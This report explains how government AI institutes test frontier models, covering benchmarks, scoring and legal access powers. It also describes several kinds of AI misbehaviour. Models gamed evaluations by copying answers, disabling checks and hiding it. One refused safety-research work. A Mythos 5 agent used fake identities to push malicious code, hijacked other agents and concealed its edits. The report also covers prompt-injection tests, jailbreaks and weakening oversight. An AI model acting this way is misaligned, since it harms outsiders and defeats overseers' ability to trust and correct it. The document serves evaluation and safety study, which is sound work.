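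The OpenMined agreement is for research, so it does not by itself give the centre access to any company's model. Its most promising early use is probably a short benchmark that a computer can mark, so that nobody needs to read the transcripts.

### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union's AI Act gives the Commission powers that no American testing body has. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the company's documents are not enough to show whether it is complying with the Act, or if the Office is investigating systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

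Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request access to a model through an online interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording probably covers fine-tuning and access to the model's internals, though the Act does not name either. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the testing. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

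These powers cover foreign companies that offer models in the EU. The Act's exemptions for open-source models do not free the most capable ones from its main safety duties. The EU could therefore demand training documents from a Chinese developer that would never sign an agreement with the American centre.

The Commission's powers are much weaker before a model is released. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development on models that have not reached the market. A company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the systemic-risk criterion, so officials may know about a model while it is still in training. But they would probably struggle to compel a test then, and a model that a company uses only internally may fall outside the Act. The code of practice fills part of the gap by getting companies that sign it to assess risks and involve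 outside evaluators before release, but those evaluators do not work for the Commission.

The American centre has therefore often had access to models earlier than the Commission could demand it, and to versions with fewer safeguards. But a company can't end its relationship with the Commission because a test went badly or another government objected. Legal powers are less useful for getting cooperation, because a company can comply by opening an interface and answering questions slowly through its lawyers. Under its voluntary arrangement with the centre, OpenAI sent engineers to Washington. If Congress passes one of the bills that would compel access, the centre should keep its voluntary agreements for everyday work and use the new power when a developer refuses to take part or withholds a version testers need.

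## How does a government laboratory measure what a model can do?

A government laboratory gives a model tasks that it can mark reliably, counts how many the model solves, and compares its score with those of other models on the same tasks. The hard parts are choosing tasks that measure the right ability and running them in a way that doesn't understate it.

In an evaluation published on 1 May, the federal centre found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, was about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI, 2026). On DeepSeek's own figures, the gap was about two months.

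### Choosing the tests

The centre settled on its overall set of benchmarks in advance and did not pick them by their results. Otherwise a tester could run twenty benchmarks and report the nine that gave a convenient answer. The published table has nine benchmarks in five fields. These are the scores, out of 100, for DeepSeek V4 Pro and two of the American models in the comparison:

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
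|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 |

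PortBench and this version of ARC-AGI-2 are held-out benchmarks, which means their owners keep the tasks private so that developers cannot train models on them. A few outside parties may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In PortBench, which the centre built, a model has to rewrite a small program in a different programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works.

CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a secret string called the flag. DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted only some of them, and the centre used those results to estimate its score on the full set.

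### Running the model

The centre ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud servers under its own control, using DeepSeek's recommended settings. This kept the private questions away from DeepSeek but made the centre responsible for any mistakes in the set-up. A wrong setting can make a model perform noticeably worse without producing an error message.

To check for such mistakes, the centre reran GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and got the score that DeepSeek had published. That is good evidence that the model was working properly on short questions, but weaker evidence that it was working properly on PortBench or the hacking challenges, where it works through many steps with tools. A fault in how the software passes tool results back to the model could lower those scores without affecting the GPQA-Diamond score.

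For the tasks that need tools, every model used the same simple scaffold, in which the model reasons, takes an action, reads the result and repeats. Each also had the same budget, measured in tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. The centre counts each output token in full, each distinct input token at 23%, and every input token, including repeats, at a further 2%.

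Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 400,000 distinct tokens of code and instructions. The scaffold sends the conversation back to the model at every step, so total input reaches 10 million tokens. The weighted total is 200,000 + 92,000 + 200,000 = 492,000, just under the 500,000 limit for SWE-bench Verified. PortBench and the hacking challenges had a limit of one million.

### Combining the scores

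There is no obvious way to average a 74 in science with a 44 on PortBench, because the tests differ in difficulty. The centre uses a method from school testing, item response theory, that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ (theta) and each task a difficulty δ (delta). The chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

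where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance. A computer estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, by finding the values that best fit the whole record of successes and failures. The centre used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including some older ones.

The formula is easier to interpret in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels δ, so the stronger model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task.

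The centre expresses ability in points, and each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 has 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800. The difference of 460 points is 2.3 steps of 200, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high (3 to the power of 2.3). If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds are then about 12.5 to 1, so it solves the task about 93% of the time (12.5 divided by 13.5).

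The same advantage raises the success rate by different amounts, depending on how often the weaker model already solves the task. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 58% of the time. On one that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 can gain less than three percentage points. This is why the three mathematics tests, on which nearly every model scores above 90, do little to separate the models.

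Each ability estimate has a margin of error. DeepSeek V4 Pro's is plus or minus 28 points, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 749, plus or minus 46. The two ranges overlap, so the centre's figures do not clearly show which model is better.

### What "eight months behind" means

The centre converts a gap in points into months by plotting each model's ability against its release date. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. Trend lines through each country's leading models gave roughly the same gap.

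Eight months was a large difference in ability because American models were improving fast. If GPT-5 was roughly level with DeepSeek V4 Pro, American developers had gained about 460 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In a slower period, the same difference in ability would equal many more months. The eight-month figure covers only released models, so a developer that keeps its best model in-house for half a year will seem less advanced than it is. The figure also doesn't predict when DeepSeek will catch up.

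DeepSeek's technical report puts DeepSeek V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old, on benchmarks that DeepSeek selected. The centre's results conflict with the report less than the headlines suggest. In the centre's table, DeepSeek V4 Pro is close to Opus 4.6 in science and ahead of it in mathematics. Most of the gap comes from ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and the hacking challenges, none of which appear in DeepSeek's report.

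One possible explanation is that DeepSeek trained its model on public tests, or on very similar material. Its gap to Opus 4.6 is 5 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and 16 on PortBench, which is private. But the two tests measure different skills, and the model may be worse at the kind of programming PortBench tests. The centre's results are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

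### Was the comparison fair?

The centre built two of the three tests on which DeepSeek V4 Pro did worst, but bias towards American models is a poor explanation for the low scores. GPT-5.4 mini did no better on either test, scoring 41 on PortBench and 32 on the hacking challenges. The centre could make its advance commitment more convincing by publishing the list of benchmarks before it tests a model.

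The weighting is easier to criticise. The five fields count equally, as do the benchmarks within each field. ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract reasoning test in the table, so one set of puzzles may count as much as all the mathematics benchmarks combined. Equal weights are a reasonable default, but a Treasury official worried about attacks on banks would care far more about the hacking score than the others.

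The statistical model also gives each AI model a single ability score, which assumes that the same tasks are hard for every model. DeepSeek V4 Pro matches Opus 4.6 in science but trails it badly in hacking, so its average of 800 points describes neither field well. In its December 2025 evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI gave only separate scores. The model beat GPT-5 by 93 to 92 on one mathematics test and lost by 40 to 73.5 on Cybench, a hacking benchmark. The centre should publish the lag in each field next to the combined figure.

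Testing every model with the same scaffold and token budget makes the comparison even, but it may not show any model's best performance. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, scaffold and budgets.

An equal token budget can also understate what a cheap model can do, because a real attacker is limited by money rather than tokens. On tasks that both models solved, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive across the seven. A second set of runs with equal spending would show what an attacker could get from each model for the same price.

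### The GLM assessments

Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished its own tests three weeks later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

This time the centre measured hacking ability on a separate scale. GLM-5.2 was about as good overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, from February 2026. It was therefore about six months behind overall but only four months behind at hacking.

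GLM-5.2 was still far behind the best models. A new test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and scores how powerful an attack it can build from each. GLM-5.2 scored 21, against 41 for GPT-5.5 and 57 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Z.ai had reported that GLM-5.2 scored between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but on PortBench it scored 42, well below the older Opus 4.6.

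China's estimated lag fell from eight months in May to six in July, but some of this apparent progress may come from a change of tests, so the estimates don't establish that the gap narrowed. The July tests added ExploitBench and had no abstract reasoning section, where DeepSeek V4 Pro had been 17 points behind Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored too close together on PortBench to show which was better.

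For the capability tests, the centre used versions of the American models without their external safety filters. It left every model's trained refusals in place, although anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove them. Those refusals probably made little difference to GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score, since the model never refused when the centre tested its safeguards on ten of those tasks.

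GLM-5.3, which the centre has also assessed, followed on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai thought the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls.

When a developer launches a model online before releasing its weights, governments have a chance to test it before a release that cannot be undone. The American and British institutes seem to have used this kind of delay in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, as available since 16 July, with its weights not yet released.

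Testing at that stage presumably means sending questions to the developer's servers, which the centre avoided doing with GLM-5.2. It could use public questions during the delay and save the private ones until it can run the weights itself.

### Contamination and weak elicitation

PortBench's private tasks guard against contamination, where a model has seen a test's questions in training. NIST is starting a wider programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, in which developers can volunteer models for tests on unseen data in a closed environment.

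Private questions are still more exposed to American developers than to Chinese ones, because the centre tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. If an American company kept those questions and trained on them, its next model would have an unfair advantage over DeepSeek's. There is no evidence that any company has done this. The centre could reduce the risk by replacing some tasks each year and checking whether models do worse on the new ones.

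Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, the opposite of what contamination does. On mathematics, the centre used a prompt from Z.ai that told GLM-5.2 to give an explanation, an exact answer and its confidence. The model's scores were 5–10% lower without these instructions. Formatting instructions are a trivial change, so a badly chosen scaffold could easily lower a model's score by more on a long hacking task.

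Testers therefore try several prompts and settings, but this creates a risk of its own. If they keep whichever prompt gives the highest score, they may have found one that suits those particular questions and works no better on others. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends dividing the tasks into three sets that do not overlap:

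- two to five tasks for early experiments;
- about 70–80% for choosing prompts and settings;
- about 20–30% for the final score, which testers should not look at until then.

A network of government institutes offers these percentages as a rule of thumb, and they suit large benchmarks best. Of the 285 hacking challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond, 57 to 86 would remain for the final score. Cybench has 40 tasks, so only 8 to 12 would remain, and a single lucky success could move the score by about ten points. For small benchmarks, it makes more sense to tune on a different set of similar tasks.

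Even a well-run benchmark may measure something narrower than its name suggests. CAISI gives the example of a claim about "mathematical reasoning" that rests only on accuracy at answering mathematics problems. Capture-the-flag challenges are a similarly narrow measure of hacking, because each one has a solution and nobody is defending the target. ExploitBench is more realistic because it uses vulnerabilities from real software, but it has no defenders either.

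### Models that cheat

An agent with tools can sometimes pass a test without doing the task. In November 2025 the centre published the results of searching its old test records for such cases. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it, whether or not the agent intends to deceive.

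The centre found two kinds of cheating. In the first, the model finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't have access to. GPT-5 searched the internet during Cybench, found a walkthrough of a challenge, copied the flag and submitted it. OpenAI's o3, which had to fix a software bug, downloaded a later version of the software in which the bug was already fixed.

The second kind takes advantage of the automatic marking. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a specific flaw that would send a server into an endless loop. It instead flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the marking program counted this as a success. In another case, o4-mini passed a coding test by disabling the check that was failing.

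Successful cheating was rare on most benchmarks. It accounted for 0.3% of attempts on Cybench and 4.8% on the centre's version of CVE-Bench, which tests the exploitation of known flaws. On SWE-bench Verified, each kind of cheating made up 0.2% of attempts or less. These are minimum figures because the AI tool that searched the records may have missed some cases.

Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. CAISI found that all 14 models in its Cybench records tried to guess a flag at least once, and none guessed correctly.

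Newer models still try to cheat on tests. In July 2026 UK AISI tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating on hacking challenges, and all five tried it, according to CyberScoop. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. Testers therefore need to check a model's actions as well as its written output.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how the centre changed its tests. Coding tests now run offline. In hacking tests, models can install software and visit a short list of approved sites. The instructions for CVE-Bench now say that crashing the server by some other method counts as a failure.

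Several AI models also read the records and flag suspicious cases for staff to check. The models became much more reliable once the centre gave them the intended solution to each task.

Stricter rules can make a test less realistic. The old CVE-Bench instructions told models not to look up "any additional information", although human security researchers routinely download a program's source code. A real attacker trying to crash a server would also use any method that worked. For hacking tests, the centre should report unintended successes separately instead of only marking them as failures, since they may reveal a different but equally useful skill.

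### NIST's advice on testing and statistics

The centre has turned some of this experience into guidance for other testers. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January and invited comments until the end of March. The guidance is voluntary and covers tests that a computer can mark.

*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) summarises the draft's main recommendations. Testers should first write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result. They should then record whether each benchmark measures that ability directly or only something related to it. According to the draft, internet access is an especially important choice because of the risk of cheating. Testers should also report margins of error and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers.

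The DeepSeek evaluation follows most of this advice, but it gives margins of error only for the ability scores, not for the headline figure of eight months derived from them.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) calls for the draft to say more about reliability, drawing on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. Agents often gave different results on the same task, or failed when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. The comment recommends running each task several times (the Princeton team used five runs) and reporting how much the results vary.

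How much reliability matters depends on the purpose of the test. If a model has a 70% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it will succeed at least once in five attempts 99.8% of the time, which is the figure that matters to a hacker who can keep trying. It will succeed in all five only 17% of the time, which matters more to a hospital that uses the model for patient records.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on all similar questions. Repeating the test many times can measure benchmark accuracy very precisely, but generalized accuracy remains uncertain because the test contains only a sample of the possible questions.

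The centre reports GPT-5.5's score on OTIS-AIME 2025 as 100.0 with a margin of 0.0. This fairly describes how the model did on those 30 questions, but a model that fails almost 10% of similar questions would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of answering every question in a random set of 30 correctly.

NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which are statistical methods closely related to the one the centre uses for its ability scores. They estimate how hard each question is and separate variation between questions from variation between answers to the same question. NIST tried them on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. Some of the AI models averaged about 83% on two sets of tasks but answered individual questions much more consistently on one set than on the other.

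These methods can also help find faulty questions. Question writers' difficulty ratings for GPQA-Diamond items were only weakly related to how hard the items were for the models. But the methods need more assumptions than a simple average, and a tester has to check that those assumptions fit the data.

### Three joint exercises

Government institutes have also tested models together, mainly to compare methods. The international network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore and the European Union, and has published three joint exercises. Adan and colleagues found that in all three, the institutes that led the work also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results.

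The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led the pilot in November 2024. The second exercise, in February 2025, covered hacking, as well as safety in different languages. Singapore led the language tests, ran the models in all ten languages on its own platform and wrote the guide for marking answers. Other members discussed which harms to include. Members including Kenya and Canada marked and analysed the answers in languages they knew. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) has separate chapters on nine of the ten languages, including Cantonese and Telugu.

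The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, led by Singapore, and one on hacking, led by the United Kingdom. The United States did not take part, but more members ran models this time. Australia carried out independent tests, as it had in the second exercise, while France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran tests or variations on them. There is no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises.

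In the fraud and leaks strand, two models acted as agents in nine languages and two others judged their behaviour. The automated judging was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. People also marked the same behaviour afterwards, but they could see the AI judges' verdicts while marking. This may have swayed them towards agreeing and made the AI judges look more accurate than they were. A fairer check would have people mark at least a sample before seeing any verdicts.

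The exercises provide more evidence about methods than about whether different laboratories get the same result from the same model. To test that, several institutes would have to set up and run the same test separately, then compare their records. The centre discovered one difference in setup by accident when it read other evaluators' published records of SWE-bench Verified. They had been running the test without internet access, while the centre's own models had been online.

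## How does it test safeguards and behaviour without causing harm?

A government laboratory can test most dangerous behaviour in a simulation, where the emails, passwords and victims are all invented. This works well for testing whether a model refuses harmful requests and whether outsiders can take control of it. It works less well for testing whether a model will misbehave unprompted, because models often detect that the situation is artificial. Testing itself can also cause harm. In July 2026, a model that UK AISI was testing tried to insert malicious code into a real software project.

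Misuse, hijacking and misalignment need separate tests. Someone with access to the hospital's discharge tool might misuse it by asking the underlying model how to make a nerve agent, and the model's safeguards should stop it from helping. Someone outside the hospital might hijack the tool by hiding instructions in a referral letter that make it send patient records to a stranger, even though the doctor using it has done nothing wrong. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents may still follow those instructions. The model might also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues an aim its users did not give it. For example, the tool might alter a patient's record, without being asked, so that its own summary looks complete.

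### Do the safeguards resist misuse?

Testers write a set of requests that a model should refuse, then send them first in plain wording and again using jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's refusals. They count how often the model complies. Marking the answers takes judgement, because a model may comply without giving any useful information, or refuse but still reveal part of the harmful instructions. Testers also need to send harmless questions on the same subjects, because a model that refused every chemistry question would get a perfect safety score but be useless to a pharmacist.

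The test need not produce anything dangerous. Testers can use many requests that the model has been trained to refuse but whose answers are harmless or widely published. They can keep the transcripts from other requests on restricted computers.

The federal centre, then called CAISI, published a comparison of this kind in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). The full evaluation used 19 benchmarks, some public and others that the centre had built privately with universities and other agencies. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

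That gap is too large to blame on chance or small differences in marking. But a model can respond to a request without giving useful help, and testing with a common technique measures only how well a model resists a fairly casual attacker. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated method of producing "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, against the best-defended systems. So the 8% should not be treated as an upper limit on what an attacker could get from the American models. For well-defended models, more informative measures would be how long a skilled team needs to find a jailbreak, how many requests it works on, and how soon the developer notices.

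Testing refusals is less useful for open-weight models, because users can train the refusals away. A sturdier safeguard would be to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data. UK AISI assessed this approach in October 2026 on open-weight models that work with proteins. Filtering was effective and did little damage to the models' other abilities, but its effects might not survive fine-tuning. A test of an open-weight model's safeguards should therefore include an attempt to remove them and a record of the resources this took.

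### Can outsiders hijack an agent?

In a hijacking test, testers give an agent an ordinary job, such as answering emails, and plant a malicious instruction in something it will read. They record whether the agent follows the instruction. The inbox, the passwords and the attacker's server are fakes on a closed network, so a successful attack harms nobody.

NIST reported that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In the simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details.

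NIST's announcement gives this ratio without the underlying rates. "Twelve times as likely" could mean 12% against 1%, or 60% against 5%. A bank deciding whether an agent should read its customers' emails needs to know the rate for the agent it plans to use. Even 1% may be too high, since an attacker who sends a thousand emails would succeed about ten times. Testers should also report how often each agent completes its assigned task, because a model that can't operate an email program can't be made to send a phishing email with it.

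Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". Such political interest is a reason for extra scrutiny, though outsiders can check much of this result because DeepSeek publishes its weights. The figures are also over a year old and are weak evidence about DeepSeek's current models.

NIST lists one joint exercise with UK AISI from 2026, the July assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. It measured hacking ability, not safeguards, and according to UK AISI's summary, Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models. A joint test of safeguards could also be useful. If both institutes attacked the same model with their own methods, they would learn whether a model that resists one team also resists the other.

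### Does the model pursue aims nobody gave it?

A capability test can end as soon as the model succeeds. Testing for misalignment is harder, as UK AISI explains, because testers have to determine whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance. A model that behaves well may be trustworthy, but it may also have seen no good opportunity to misbehave or suspected that someone was watching.

UK AISI first described its attempt at this in November 2025. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. Each model played a research assistant inside a frontier AI company. Tasks included generating training data, summarising experiments and choosing a system for monitoring another model.

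Some of this research aimed to make an AI model less likely to preserve itself or to report people to the authorities. A model whose goals conflicted with this aim could sabotage the project by covertly doing the work badly. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the type of work, whether the tested model was studying itself or another model, and whether it worked alone or with a user.

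All of this took place in a simulated company. A second AI model, working through an open-source tool called Petri, played the user and made up the result of every command the tested model gave. The standard version of Petri often produced suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results, so the researchers built their own version that imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

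They found no sabotage by any of the four models. An AI grader flagged a small share of the runs. People reviewed some of the flagged runs and judged all of those to be false alarms. Usually the model had given a reasonable justification for a poor choice.

They did find that Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, for example on the grounds that a model should be able to report wrongdoing or should not take part in its own training. Outside the tests, Sonnet 4.5 even refused to help format the scenario descriptions used in the study. An open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage, but it limits what the study can show, because a model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it.

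The researchers checked how realistic their simulation was by comparing it with records of UK AISI staff using Claude Code. On the same everyday tasks, the best model could tell the simulated record from the real one only 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models were much better at recognising the sabotage scenarios, often because the work was more sensitive than anything in the real records. A more realistic simulation would not entirely solve this problem, because the situations in which sabotage would matter most are unusual.

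The researchers could conclude much less about GPT-5 than about the Anthropic models, because they could read all of the Anthropic models' reasoning but none of GPT-5's. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and Opus 4.5 in 17%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but that doesn't rule out that it recognised the scenarios as tests, since it writes little while using tools and its reasoning was hidden. The finding of no sabotage is also weaker for GPT-5, because reviewers had only its actions and a few words to judge whether it had done a task badly on purpose.

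Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident of not being caught, or in response to a trigger they did not try. They tested a limited set of scenarios and only one kind of harm. The study is good evidence that these models did not sabotage research frequently and clumsily, but weak evidence about whether they did so rarely or concealed it well.

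### Models may become harder to monitor

Testers may learn less from the reasoning of future models, even with full access to it. In May 2026 UK AISI published *Loss of oversight*, which examines how well today's methods of overseeing AI would work as models improve, and how they could fail. For example, a future model might solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning, or control what its reasoning reveals.

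A laboratory that received such a model's full reasoning would be in much the same position as UK AISI was with GPT-5. Testers can prepare by measuring how difficult a problem each new model can solve without written reasoning. If a model can plan sabotage that way, an innocent-looking transcript offers little reassurance.

### The July 2026 incident

UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are practice networks that imitate real ones. Its staff ran one challenge 122 times with seven models, each of which had to break in and find a protected piece of data. The staff had switched off the developers' cyber filters and left the agents connected to the internet so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would.

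On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, staff found that an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The agent had researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

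The agent under test also sent malicious files and messages to real people, and tried to hijack other people's AI agents by planting instructions where it thought they might read and obey them. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

The institute counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only inside an isolated environment. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm, but admits that in several cases human vigilance prevented it rather than a technical barrier.

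The agent used an internet connection that the testers had given it, rather than breaking out of its sandbox. The institute says it had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to avoid real people, because this had not seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going out of bounds. But the mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also attacked outsiders in some runs where they had everything they needed.

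Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. The alert came from general network security, and nobody had built a system to watch the agents during the test.

### Replaying the attack

The obvious innocent explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour is that it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident with no internet connection.

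On long tasks, the software around a model regularly replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change. They removed misleading words such as "persona", which made real people sound invented, then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the responses to its commands. In separate runs, the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

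With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and against the rules. But when it was doing the task, it carried on attacking in every run, even with all 16 facts. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The explicit prohibition worked much better than the facts did, but a laboratory could not rely on it.

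The model's explanations were often poor. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for Claude in the project in 90% of its answers, as a sign that the maintainer was an invented target, although many human programmers keep such a file because they use Claude. In other answers it argued circularly that a proper exercise would never require an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer could not be one. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish the job, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm this.

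They also tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. The table shows those rates and the main explanation found in the models' reasoning when they did not carry out an attack.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
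| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Against the rules or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be too difficult. A more capable model that reasoned the same way might attempt it. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs.

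GPT-6 Astra's result is also difficult to interpret because the model correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 wrongly said this during the real incident, and OpenAI has found models expressing the same belief in 0.76% of its own staff's real use.

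### Anthropic's account

Anthropic's first statement focused more on testing than on the model, saying that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about evaluating capable agents safely, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In October the company published its own analysis alongside the institute's. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

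The developer and the tester agree on the main facts, and neither puts all the blame on the other. They differ over why Anthropic's newer models do better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the competing explanations as better training and greater awareness of being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. The institute therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. Its caution seems right, since both changes happened at once and the published tests don't separate their effects.

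Anthropic had found similar trouble in tests of its own models. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reported on 30 July three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Nobody had meant to give the models internet access, but an outside evaluator's test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic says the models had been told they were in a simulation with no connection, which makes their mistake easier to understand. The incidents also show that a laboratory can accidentally break a strict rule against internet access.

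### Keeping the agents isolated

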